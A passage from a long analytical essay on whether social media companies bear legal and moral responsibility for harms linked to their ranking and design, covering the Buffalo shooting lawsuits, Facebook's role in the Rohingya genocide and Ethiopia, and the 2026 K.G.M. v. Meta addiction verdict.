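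The 2019 change also shows that YouTube could recommend a type of video less often without removing it or banning the people who watched it. The company could cite this precaution after 2019, but before then it would have had to explain why it had not yet taken a step that was evidently possible.

### The attacker's own choice

On Hart and Honoré's account, Gendron's choice looks like a clear case of an intervening act. He was an adult who intended to kill, and his months of planning rule out a sudden loss of control. But it is again doubtful whether he met the condition of acting independently of any motive the companies had supplied. In court in 2023, Gendron said that hatred had driven him and that he had believed what he "read online", according to Associated Press' *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

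"Online" covers more than recommendations, however. WXXI News reports that a 2022 investigation by New York's attorney general identified 4chan and Reddit in particular as influences on Gendron's beliefs. But Lindley notes that the families accepted that 4chan does not use recommendation algorithms. Anyone who visits 4chan can find racist material without a recommender. So even if reading online gave Gendron his motive, ranking may have contributed little or nothing to it. A statement at a sentencing hearing is also weak evidence of cause, since a killer has reasons to blame what he read.

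The usual reply to Hart and Honoré is that a free choice does not relieve those who acted earlier of responsibility if they could foresee it. Howard's unlit garage fits this reply because robbery is what lighting helps to prevent. New York's judges accepted this principle when they asked whether the shooting was a foreseeable consequence of the platforms' design. That question would have been pointless if any deliberate crime ended the inquiry.

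Whether an event is foreseeable depends on how it is described. Nobody at Meta could have foreseen that Gendron would attack that supermarket on that day. At a hearing in Rochester, WHEC reported, Meta's lawyer Eric Shumsky argued more broadly that a murderous rampage "is not a foreseeable risk of having a social media service". He pointed out that hundreds of millions of people use these services without committing such an attack. But this shows only that any one user is very unlikely to commit one. Drivers can foresee that speeding makes a fatal crash more likely, even though they know that almost every journey ends safely.

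Judge Halligan, whose vote decided the New York case, had better reasons. Goldman quotes her concern that if a correlation between social media use and some harmful act were enough, "the potential liability would sweep broadly". She is right that correlation is not enough, because angry young men may just spend more time online. A randomised comparison of two feeds would address this problem, but the families had no such evidence, and if it exists, only a company could have produced it.

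Halligan also relied on how painstakingly Gendron had planned the attack. The planning makes Gendron more clearly responsible, but it has less bearing on whether a feed helped give him the idea. Once he had chosen a target and begun to prepare, another racist post probably changed little. The case that ranking contributed therefore depends more on what he was recommended in the months before he decided to attack, when his views could still have developed differently.

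According to The Straits Times, Judge Rivera wrote in her dissent that juries should decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings had put the companies on notice. Frequent shootings show that some users will become killers, but not, by themselves, that a company's design makes this more likely. Designers can be blamed for not changing the design only if they knew, or could have found out, that it had this effect. An internal finding that recommendations were drawing people into extremist groups would be much better notice than news reports of shootings.

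Evidence can support a judgement about designers without explaining a particular murder. Roof's Facebook activity, as M.P. described it, does not show that he would have spared her father if Facebook had recommended different groups. Gendron's diary shows that he felt unable to stop, but not what he would have done with another feed. The YouTube studies make it unlikely that recommendations were drawing large numbers of previously uninterested people into extremism after 2019. They do not rule out a small added risk among people who were already resentful, the group in which the danger is greatest and surveys have the fewest participants.

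Designers can act on that risk before anyone has measured its effect on deaths. A resentful man could find an extremist group by searching for it, so he loses little if the recommender stops suggesting it. The case for hiding accurate crime reports from everyone who clicks on them is weaker, because many harmless readers would lose information they have good reason to want.

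## Myanmar: ethnic hostility older than the platform

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began to drive the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the north of Rakhine State. Soldiers attacked villages in the early hours, shot people as they fled, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned families alive in their homes. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative and called for senior officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

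The gunmen in Charleston and Buffalo were individuals, but in Myanmar the state and much of the population shared the hostility, which was decades older than Facebook. The mission describes how the state had gradually excluded the Rohingya from the nation since the 1960s, leaving them in effect stateless. Meta's critics accept this history but argue that the company made an old hatred more dangerous, after years of warnings, and owes the survivors something as a result.

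### The army and its audience

In mid-2018 about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study Facebook commissioned from the non-profit BSR. The UN mission wrote that for most of them, Facebook was the internet. The company had no staff or offices in the country.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes how people linked to the army and radical Buddhist nationalist groups flooded Facebook with warnings of a Muslim takeover and portrayed the Rohingya as sub-human invaders. On 1 September 2017, the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, posted that "our country has no Rohingya race". In another post at the height of the killings, he described the "Bengali problem" as an "unfinished job". The UN mission later cited this remark as a sign of genocidal intent.

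Facebook already had an example of a rumour turning deadly. In July 2014 a viral post falsely blamed two Muslim men in Mandalay for the rape of a Buddhist girl. Buddhists and Muslims fought in the streets, people died, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site.

Unlike a riot of that kind, the 2017 operations were carried out under military command. The UN mission found that the army had been airlifting troops into Rakhine since early August and that its commanders had effective control of the soldiers. Soldiers following orders to burn villages would not have needed content in a feed to prompt them. Similar operations had driven out 87,000 Rohingya after October 2016.

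If Facebook contributed to those killings, it probably did so less directly. Some local men joined in, mostly by looting and burning, although the mission thought the army had organised them. People who have read for years that their neighbours are invaders may also be less willing to hide them, or to protest when the soldiers come. This would make such a campaign easier for the generals, but nobody can say how much easier without knowing what the generals would have done if the public had been less hostile.

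### Hosting, moderation and ranking

People who say Facebook contributed to the violence may mean that it gave propagandists somewhere to publish, that it left up posts that broke its rules, or that its software showed those posts to more people. The UN mission, BSR and Amnesty support these claims to different degrees.

| | Hosting | Moderation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission | Facebook was a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate | The company's response was "slow and ineffective" | Its paragraph on Facebook does not mention ranking |
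| BSR | "Bad actors" used the site to incite violence | The company needed far more staff who understood Myanmar | Recommends research into how hate speech spreads |
| Amnesty | Accounts linked to the army flooded the site | The company repeatedly failed to enforce its rules | The software actively promoted the hatred |

In March 2018 the UN mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" (TRT World, *UN investigators cite Facebook role in Rohingya crisis*, 2018). In its written report that September, the mission described the role as "significant". It also asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. The written report is the safer guide because in it the investigators admitted how much they did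 not know.

The evidence of failed moderation is strong. Facebook's staff admitted in mid-2014 that they had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. According to Amnesty, local activists warned the company repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, sometimes at its California headquarters, and told it explicitly that it risked contributing to a genocide. The UN mission also tried several times to report a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor". More than 1,000 people had shared the post, and some commenters wanted him dead.

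The evidence about ranking is thinner. Amnesty relies heavily on documents Frances Haugen leaked. In 2016, internal research on extremism concluded that "[o]ur recommendation systems grow the problem". In August 2019, an employee wrote that features such as recommendations were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. These documents suggest that ranking helped hatred spread in general, and the 2016 research gave the company notice of this before the massacres. But they do not measure the effect of ranking in Myanmar in 2017. The 2018 formula came too late to contribute to the attacks of autumn 2017, although the formula before it may have had a similar effect.

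Activists in Myanmar ran a campaign against hate speech called Panzagar, or "flower speech", and Facebook supported it by releasing a set of stickers that users could put on hateful posts in protest. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed it to more people. This is one person's account, but a formula that counts responses regardless of their meaning would have this effect. The engineers could easily have fixed the problem by not counting those stickers.

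The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyzes material from 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017 to establish the army's role in spreading hate speech. Determining what ranking contributed to that spread would also require Facebook's records of whom the software showed each post to, and why.

Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, gave the company's reply to BSR's assessment in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. He agreed that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent others from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". This admission covers hosting and moderation but not ranking, and most of the remedies he listed were also about moderation. The company had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and had acted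 on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in three months. It had found 63% of these itself, up from 13% in late 2017.

That percentage leaves out everything the company missed. An internal document from July 2019, quoted by Amnesty, estimated that Facebook acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. The problem has also persisted. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports 612 posts, found over one year on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, that international law allows or requires states to restrict.

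Warofka announced two changes to distribution. Facebook would show violent and dehumanising comments to fewer people while moderators reviewed them, and it planned to do the same with posts from people in Myanmar who published sensational material. By November 2018, then, the company accepted that it could reduce the reach of certain posts in one country. Amnesty later asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its software from amplifying hatred of the Rohingya. Meta said it could not discuss that period because of continuing lawsuits. It may have had sound legal reasons for not answering, but it holds most of the evidence.

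### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish three ways a company can be involved in an abuse. A factory that poisons a village's well causes the harm, and should stop. A clothing brand that doubles its order overnight, knowing the supplier will lock the workers in to finish it, contributes to the harm. It should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has to reduce the remaining harm. If the supplier secretly passes the sewing to a workshop that uses child labour, the brand is only linked to the harm through its business relationships. What it should do then depends on how much influence it has, how severe the abuse is, how important the relationship is to its business, and whether ending the relationship would make things worse for the victims.

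The degree of involvement matters because a company that causes or contributes to an abuse is also responsible for providing the victims with a remedy. A company that is only linked to the abuse is still expected to act, but BSR says the nature of that action is very different.

BSR placed Facebook in the mildest grade. It held that Facebook, through its own actions, "does not cause or contribute to" the security risks BSR listed, but was linked to them through users who broke the rules. Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed substantially, directly by amplifying the hatred and indirectly by enabling and encouraging the army's actions.

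The two were partly answering different questions. BSR assessed risks over the next five years, although it noted that many of them had already come about. It also described the main risk as users' hateful posts that Facebook fails to find and remove, which leaves out ranking. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR says that it kept editorial control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) observes that news outlets reported the assessment as a confession by Facebook, perhaps partly because of the company's own note, although the findings give a different picture.

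BSR's treatment of free speech makes its grading harder to defend. It says that Facebook does contribute to a violation when it removes a legitimate post by mistake, presumably because removing a post is the company's own act. But so is putting a post at the top of a million feeds. If a wrongful removal counts as a contribution, so should a wrongful promotion, and Facebook can claim to be merely linked only when it hosted a post and did nothing to spread it.

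On that reading, Meta probably contributed to the spread of hatred against the Rohingya, though the evidence does not show by how much. It is less certain that Meta contributed to the killings, because the army planned and carried them out. It is also hard to see why a company that hears the same warning for five years should stay in the mildest grade, even for content it only hosted, when the clothing brand could not plead ignorance once the children's parents had come to it.

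The Guiding Principles treat the state as the main protector of rights, but a state may lack the means or the will to protect anyone, as Wodajo and McDonald (2024) point out in *Platform Enabled Structural Harms & The Limits of the Current Accountability Regime*. In Myanmar, the army was itself attacking the Rohingya. Wodajo and McDonald argue that blaming particular wrongdoers also misses the social structures that made the Rohingya a target, and they propose that companies, governments and affected communities share a political responsibility to change those structures. This may be a good way to reform an industry, but it is less useful to a refugee who wants to know who will pay for a school.

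### Whether Meta was a co-author

Juan Espindola's *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity* (2024) argues that Meta did more than contribute to atrocity. Espindola, a political theorist, rejects what he calls the neutrality view, which likens Meta to an arms dealer whose customers bring their own hatred. On this view, Meta is at most to blame for failing to foresee or stop what its users do. Espindola believes the view is wrong about where the hatred comes from.

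Espindola argues that Meta's software promotes speech that frightens or enrages people, because such speech holds their attention, and that the software encourages the habits that produce more of it. He is concerned with "toxic speech", which includes false warnings that a group is planning an attack. Such a warning can make violence look like self-defence even if it expresses no hatred. Because Meta chooses what its software rewards, Espindola calls the company a co-creator of the toxic speech on its site.

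Meta could reply that it only arranges what other people write. An American appeals court said much the same in *Force v. Facebook*, a case about posts that celebrated attacks on Israelis. Espindola answers that an artist who makes a collage is its author, even if other people took all the photographs.

But the artist is the author of the collage, not of the photographs. By the same reasoning, Meta would be the author of the whole feed that a man in Mandalay saw one evening, but not of the commander's post within it. Howard's argument about harmless posts that do damage only when software gathers them also concerns the whole. An artist also looks at the photographs and means something by combining them, whereas nobody at Meta looked at that man's feed.

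A closer comparison is a newspaper editor who tells her staff to print whichever letters will draw the most replies, and never reads the page. She did not write the letters, but if the page fills with threats, she is responsible for printing them, and more so once readers have come to her office to complain.

Ranking comes closest to authorship when it changes what people write, as when the Polish party made its posts more negative because attacks drew more engagement. One test is whether the same words would have been written without the ranking. The commander would almost certainly have written his post anyway, since he was a general announcing official policy, not writing for clicks. But if someone posts ten rumours, sees that the one about a rape gets the most shares and invents another like it, the ranking has partly shaped what they wrote. How much of the hatred of the Rohingya arose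 in this second way is a factual question that analogies cannot answer.

Espindola's other main idea is that Meta manipulates its users, by which he means that it influences them in a deliberately hidden way to control them. He holds the company fully responsible for its own manipulation, but only partly responsible for manipulation by propagandists who use its tools. He does not hold it fully responsible for the atrocities, because they also depended on political leaders and social divisions that Meta did not control.

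These limits are sensible, and once they are accepted, the word "co-creator" adds little. Espindola wants truth commissions to examine Meta's algorithms, and he wants the company to redesign them instead of just removing posts faster. Both demands follow from the weaker claim that Meta decided how widely each post would spread.

The stronger claim also has drawbacks. Espindola thinks removing toxic posts threatens free speech less if the platform partly induced them, because they then express their writers' autonomy less. But activists who defended the Rohingya used the same ranked site, so if ranking makes a post less its writer's own, their appeals for help would also deserve less protection. Calling Meta an author could even help it in an American court, where, as the Buffalo case showed, a company can claim constitutional protection for its own speech.

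### Harm confined to places that were already hostile

If social media adds to violence only in places with an old hatred, both its defenders and its critics could welcome that finding. In an invented study, Facebook reaches 100 towns one after another, in random order. In the 50 towns with a history of attacks on a minority, attacks rise from 20 a year to 30 after it arrives. In the other 50, there is one attack a year both before and after. A defender will say that the hatred came first, because the platform had no effect where there was none. A critic will say that the platform made the hatred deadlier, because there were ten more attacks a year after it arrived. Both are right, because the two causes interact, as the grievance and the ranking did in the first section's figures.

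A company can also use this pattern to decide where to act. If the risk is confined to 50 of 100 towns, all with a known history of hostility, the company can hire moderators and slow down resharing there, and leave the other towns alone. It couldn't target its response this way if the risk were spread evenly. The older and better documented the hatred is, the weaker the company's excuse for being surprised. UN special rapporteurs had been presenting yearly reports on human rights in Myanmar for nearly three decades.

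The empirical evidence is mixed. Espindola cites research in which hostility between groups on social media predicted violence when they met in person. This does not show that the posts caused the violence, because groups that are about to fight will probably insult each other first. He also cites experiments in which changes to people's feeds, such as showing the newest posts first instead of ranking them, did not meaningfully change their political attitudes. One of these experiments took place during an election campaign, and the paper reporting it warns that the effects could be greater in countries with a less independent press or weaker regulation. Myanmar had both problems, but this warning does not establish that the effects were greater there.

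Even the hypothetical study would not settle what happened to the Rohingya. It compares towns with Facebook to towns without it, so it cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effects of hosting and moderation. Because it counts attacks by neighbours, it would also be more useful for understanding the Mandalay riots than an operation in which generals decided where to send their troops.

### Ethiopia and the second warning

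From 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia's government fought a civil war against forces from the Tigray region. Espindola attributes most of the war's atrocities to government forces. Facebook had about 6 million users in the country. In July 2021 the prime minister called Tigrayan rebels a "weed" in a post that stayed up long after the war had begun. That September, a post falsely accused people from a Qemant minority village of hijacking a bus. Attackers then pillaged and razed the village over several days.

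Espindola doubts that Meta could ever have credibly said that what happened in Myanmar was unpredictable, and the Mandalay riots and the activists' warnings are good reasons to share his doubt. Meta did not have that excuse in Ethiopia. Human rights groups and fact-checkers also contacted the company there about posts against ethnic minorities, and many complained that it had at best listened without following through.

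Meta should have learned from Myanmar that when leaders turn on a minority, in languages that few of its moderators can read, calls for violence will spread faster than it can remove them, even though it could not have foreseen the war in Tigray from that experience. Yet its moderators still did not cover all of the main languages of the Tigray conflict. Meta had outsourced part of the work to a contractor in Kenya, where moderators were under constant pressure to work quickly rather than carefully. Its public response was again mostly about moderation, including a longer list of banned slurs in four Ethiopian languages.

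Espindola thinks this response comes from asking the wrong thing of the company. Meta needs to foresee the effect of its own software, which it designs and can test, rather than what each user is planning, which would be a "Herculean task". When Facebook limited deep reshares in Ethiopia, nobody had to recognise a slur or decide whether to silence a country's prime minister.

The company could fairly object that this is easy to say afterwards. Many countries have a persecuted minority and millions of Facebook users, and in most of them no massacre follows. Suppose 30 countries fit the description and one of them suffers mass killings in the next two years. An alarm raised in all 30 would be false 29 times. A one-in-30 chance of mass killings would be a poor reason to shut Facebook down in all these countries, but it could be reason enough to slow long chains of reshares there, since the harm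 is usually that some jokes and news travel less far. The harm is greater in wartime, when the same limit could delay a warning that soldiers are coming, so the company would still need people who know the country and can make exceptions.

### What the survivors have asked for

Civil claims against Meta on behalf of the Rohingya began in Britain and the United States in December 2021. By September 2022, Amnesty International counted at least three active cases seeking a remedy for them. Espindola cites another lawsuit, from December 2022, that accused Meta of inflaming the war in Ethiopia. A criminal trial is much less likely, because the International Criminal Court is not set up to prosecute companies. The court also requires proof of intent, and even Meta's critics rarely accuse it of wanting a genocide.

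A civil claim in America faces some of the obstacles that defeated the families in Charleston and Buffalo. The causal chain is also longer, because a Rohingya family would have to connect Facebook's ranking to soldiers acting under orders.

Refugee groups in the Bangladeshi camps also asked Meta directly for $1 million to fund an education project, but Meta refused. According to UN figures quoted by Amnesty International, schooling for the Rohingya needed $70.5 million in 2022 and had received 1.6% of it, or about $1.1 million, so the $1 million would have nearly doubled the money available.

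One of the refugees, a 21-year-old called Sawyeddollah, told Amnesty that his community was "living in this hell because of many different [actors], including Facebook". This claim is more careful than saying that Facebook caused the genocide, and it is enough to support the request. Meta could owe something towards the schools without being responsible for any particular death. If Meta fears that paying would invite similar claims after every conflict in which people had used its platform, it could limit such payments to countries where it had ignored repeated and specific warnings, as it did in Myanmar.

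## K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube: habit and a child who was already struggling

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. Unlike the Rohingya or the families in Charleston and Buffalo, she sued over what the platforms had done to her directly as a user, not over violence committed by soldiers or gunmen. The companies mainly argued that she had been unhappy for other reasons, some of which predated her accounts.

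### A childhood online

K.G.M. began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long". IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction, Jury Awards $6M* reports that she had posted 284 videos on YouTube by the end of primary school. She testified that she stopped engaging with her family because social media took up all her time, and that her anxiety and depression began at ten. Her later diagnoses also included body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice.

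K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed features that keep a session going, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. STRIPED's *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), a white paper from a Harvard public-health programme, explains that these features remove natural stopping points, whatever the user is looking at. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* also lists recommendation systems among the features her side criticised. Autoplay and endless scrolling affect how many of the recommender's choices a user sees before she stops, though they do not make those choices.

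The defence focused on K.G.M.'s home life. According to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), the companies said that her mother had abused her verbally and physically, her father had left when she was three, and she feared her sister, who had an eating disorder, would kill herself. They also alleged that she had been exposed to domestic violence, which she denied witnessing. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media "as the cause" of her problems.

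One therapist treated K.G.M. for years without ever concluding that Instagram or YouTube was a root cause of her mental health issues, according to *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (Daily Journal, 2026). *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a former therapist's testimony that a volatile mix of circumstances was responsible, not social media use alone.

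"Not alone" is compatible with social media being one of several causes. A therapist treating a frightened child has good reason to start with her family, and may never ask about autoplay. Still, if social media had filled K.G.M.'s days as completely as she said, it would probably have come up often in treatment, and the companies argued that the records showed it had played only a limited role in those sessions. The testimony is therefore some evidence that the platforms mattered less than she claimed, but not evidence that they had no effect.

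YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media, that her use had declined as she grew older, and that she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average. But Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14, so while that figure is a good response to a complaint about Shorts, it is a poor response to one about autoplay when she was six.

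### Judging the design without the posts

Because of Section 230, the law that had blocked the Charleston suit, jurors were told not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. Meta had argued that endless scrolling harmed nobody by itself and had only led her to content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument in a pretrial order of the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025). She wrote that a feature that drives someone to keep viewing harmful content can be a source of liability in its own right, and that K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling itself harmed her.

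As in the Buffalo case, the features and the posts may have done harm only in combination. The instruction to ignore the posts is easier to apply to some of K.G.M.'s injuries than to others. A child who watches cat videos until three in the morning loses as much sleep and family time as one who watches anything else. The instruction is harder to apply to body dysmorphia, because pictures of other people's bodies probably affect how a girl sees her own. A juror who followed it strictly would have had to imagine how much of the disorder would have developed if the feed had shown other pictures.

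K.G.M. testified that cyberbullying and similar experiences made her feel bad, but being away from social media made her feel worse, so she kept scrolling. The bullying came from other users, but her lawyers attributed her difficulty in leaving to the platforms' design. Fear of missing what people were saying about her could also have kept her there, even without autoplay.

### What the jurors decided

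The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contained seven questions about Meta, and a matching form contained the same seven about YouTube. The jurors answered yes to all of them. They found that each company had been negligent in the design or operation of its platform, and that this negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." On the other five questions, which were about warnings, they found that each company knew or should have known that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it, that a reasonable company would have warned them, and that its failure to warn was also a substantial factor in her harm.

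These forms did not require jurors to say which feature was to blame. A juror who blamed only the notifications would have ticked the same box as one who blamed only the recommendations. The verdict is therefore better evidence of what jurors thought about Instagram as a whole than of what they thought about its recommender.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and, after finding malice, oppression or fraud, another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. On the damages form, the two companies' shares had to add up to 100%, and there was no line for K.G.M., her family, or TikTok and Snap, which had settled with her before the trial. A juror who thought her home life had caused most of the harm would still have had to divide all the responsibility between Meta and YouTube.

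The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and harm and 9 to 3 on damages and the division of responsibility, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil trial.

Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Meta had shown a "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of its young users, according to K.G.M.'s lawyers, who quote her ruling in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Disregard is closer to the arms dealer's indifference than to a wish to hurt anyone, so the finding of malice does not mean that the jurors thought Meta wanted K.G.M. to suffer.

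Meta appealed that summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal in July. The appeals raise issues besides causation. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* objects that K.G.M.'s lawyers got around Section 230 and the First Amendment by treating a service that conveys speech as a badly designed product. If an appeals court agrees, the companies could win without the court deciding whether the features harmed her. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the companies could also argue that causation was not cleanly proved in a case involving earlier trauma.

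Later cases have added little evidence. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) reports that the next individual trial, due in July, did not take place because the plaintiff settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reported in November that another pair of claims settled two days before opening statements. A company may settle because it expects to lose, but it may also want to save legal fees or keep its executives off the witness stand. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury in a separate child safety case ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and the total later rose above $940 million.

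### Harm with more than one cause

The phrase "substantial factor" comes from a standard California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), which defines it as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Under a companion instruction on multiple causes, a careless defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor, so an abusive home would not be a defence by itself.

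A very minor contribution counts if it really did cause harm, but an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" one does not. In *Rutherford*, a case cited in the official notes to the instruction (reproduced in California Business Lawyer's *430. Causation*), the jury assigned the defendant only 1.2% of the fault.

An optional sentence in the instruction makes the standard harder for plaintiffs to meet. It says that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which brings back the but-for test. The highest court of Massachusetts went further in a ruling reproduced in MCLE's *Doull v Foster* (2021). It abandoned the substantial-factor test as "unnecessarily confusing" and told courts to ask, in most cases, whether the harm would have happened anyway.

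Whether K.G.M. would have suffered the same harm without Instagram depends on how one describes the harm. Even if she would have been depressed anyway, her depression might have been shorter or less severe. Calvert's lawyers faced a similar difficulty when the judge looked at his eventual ruin instead of his particular losses.

Two further rules deal with people who were already unwell or unusually easy to hurt. Under the aggravation rule, if the defendant's wrongful conduct made a physical or emotional condition worse, jurors must compensate the plaintiff for that effect. Advocate's *The eggshell plaintiff*, an article for Californian trial lawyers, quotes the instruction. The susceptible-victim rule is the thin-skull rule from the first section. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3928. Unusually Susceptible Plaintiff* (2025), jurors must award full compensation for the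 damage done "even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered similar injury".

To illustrate how the rules fit together, suppose two girls use the same carelessly designed app, but only one has a calm home. The table gives the number of weeks in a year that each girl is too depressed to go to school.

| | Without the careless features | With them | Added by the features |
|---|---|---|---|
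| Girl with a calm home | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Girl who was already struggling | 12 | 30 | 18 |

The company has to pay the second girl for 18 of the 30 weeks she lost. The aggravation rule covers only the worsening, which excludes the 12 weeks she would have lost anyway. The susceptible-victim rule makes the company pay for all 18 remaining weeks, even though a sturdier child would have lost only two.

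The jurors in K.G.M.'s case evidently applied the substantial-factor standard, because the questions they answered use its wording. The verdict forms do not mention aggravation or susceptibility, but Judge Kuhl may still have explained those rules to the jury, since judges give such instructions separately. It is also unclear from the damages whether the jurors subtracted anything for troubles K.G.M. would have had anyway. Two jurors told reporters that they had reached the $6 million total by estimating what an average person might earn, while considering what she had been through and what job she could now hold.

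### A weakness and a habit

The thin-skull rule seems fair because the victim did nothing wrong. If a careless driver hits a man whose bones break easily, someone has to pay for the extra fractures, and it is fairer for the driver to pay than the man. The same reasoning applies to a fragile mind. In *Schafer v. Hoffman*, a Colorado case summarised by LexPlug, the court applied the rule to people who were merely predisposed to injury, even if no doctor had identified a specific condition beforehand.

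This reasoning is harder to apply to a habit than to a broken skull because a user decides, in some sense, to watch another video. Suppose a recovering alcoholic tells a caterer that he cannot have alcohol, and the caterer carelessly serves him a pudding soaked in rum. The alcoholic then drinks for a month and loses his job. The pudding would have given any other guest a slight headache at most.

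It seems right to hold the caterer responsible for at least the first days of drinking. The man didn't want his craving, just as the other man didn't want brittle bones. The reason to be careful about the first drink was what alcohol does to people like him, so the caterer isn't excused because the man reached for the second himself. The case is weaker for the fourth week, particularly if he had refused his sister's offer to drive him to a clinic. The law can reduce damages for losses that the injured person could reasonably have avoided, much as the court would have cut Calvert's damages by 30%.

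So the moral case for the rule extends to a habit when the carelessness lay in making the habit harder to resist. The case weakens as the person gets real opportunities to stop, but much less so for a child. A nine-year-old has had little chance to learn what her habits are, and she can't be expected to arrange therapy for herself.

K.G.M.'s case also differs from that of the student in the first section, who had her habit before she opened her account. At six, K.G.M. presumably had no scrolling habit for the platforms to amplify, but she may already have been unhappy. If so, "she was like that already" may be true of her sadness but false of her compulsive use, which developed on the platforms. The companies would then need another answer to the charge that they produced her compulsive use.

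These rules determine how much a careless party owes, and they apply only after a plaintiff has proved carelessness, so they don't show that the companies did anything wrong. A bus company does not have to compensate a passenger with thin bones who is injured by an ordinary bump in the road. If keeping children on an app for as long as possible is acceptable, it does not become negligent because one of the children was fragile, unless the company knew or should have known that many of them would be.

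### How much use is compulsive

In court, Mark Zuckerberg gave the simplest version of the argument that people use these products by choice. If people feel they are not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" (quoted in The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). They may lack self-control, and economists have tried to measure how often that is the reason.

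In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Their experiment followed about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. They paid some participants, chosen at random, to use certain apps less for three weeks. Compared with the others, these participants used those apps for 56 fewer minutes a day during the paid period and 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after it. This suggests that people open an app today partly because they opened it yesterday. Other participants could set limits on their own future use, as described in the section on entrapment.

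The 31% is an estimate from a model of a person who forms habits and is more tempted in the moment than she would like to be. The researchers used the two results to estimate how much she would use the apps without that temptation. For someone who spends three hours a day on social media, 31% is about 56 minutes.

The estimate is an average for adults who volunteered for a study in 2020, and it assumes that what people plan in advance is what they really want. But someone might sensibly plan to read more and then, after a hard day, just as sensibly decide to watch videos. People also apparently endorse the other 69% of their use, so the estimate does not support the view that social media is only a trap. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's suggestion that continued use shows a good experience. K.G.M.'s testimony is also evidence against that suggestion, since she kept scrolling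 because stopping felt worse.

Whether such use makes adolescents ill is a separate question. Before the trial, Kuhl allowed ten experts to testify for the plaintiffs, although she found that many of the studies they relied on were based on correlations, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). Heavy use and misery can be correlated because the use makes teenagers miserable, because miserable teenagers go online to escape, or because a violent home leads to both. In K.G.M.'s case, the defence proposed almost exactly the second and third explanations.

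The 2023 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reviewed the research and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. The committee still thought some features and uses could harm some young people. An average effect near zero can hide harm to individuals. If an app leaves ten children in a hundred worse off and ten better off by the same amount, the average effect is zero, but the ten who are worse off still have a complaint.

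A study by Xiao and colleagues in *JAMA* (2025) comes closer to K.G.M.'s claim because it separated compulsive use from time spent. It followed more than 4,000 American children from around the age of ten. Those whose use of social media or phones was highly addictive, or became more so, had roughly two to three times the risk of later suicidal behaviour compared with those whose addictive use stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not linked to such an increase. This fits the view that losing control matters more than the number of hours. But the study was observational, and a child who is becoming depressed may lose control of her phone use as an early symptom.

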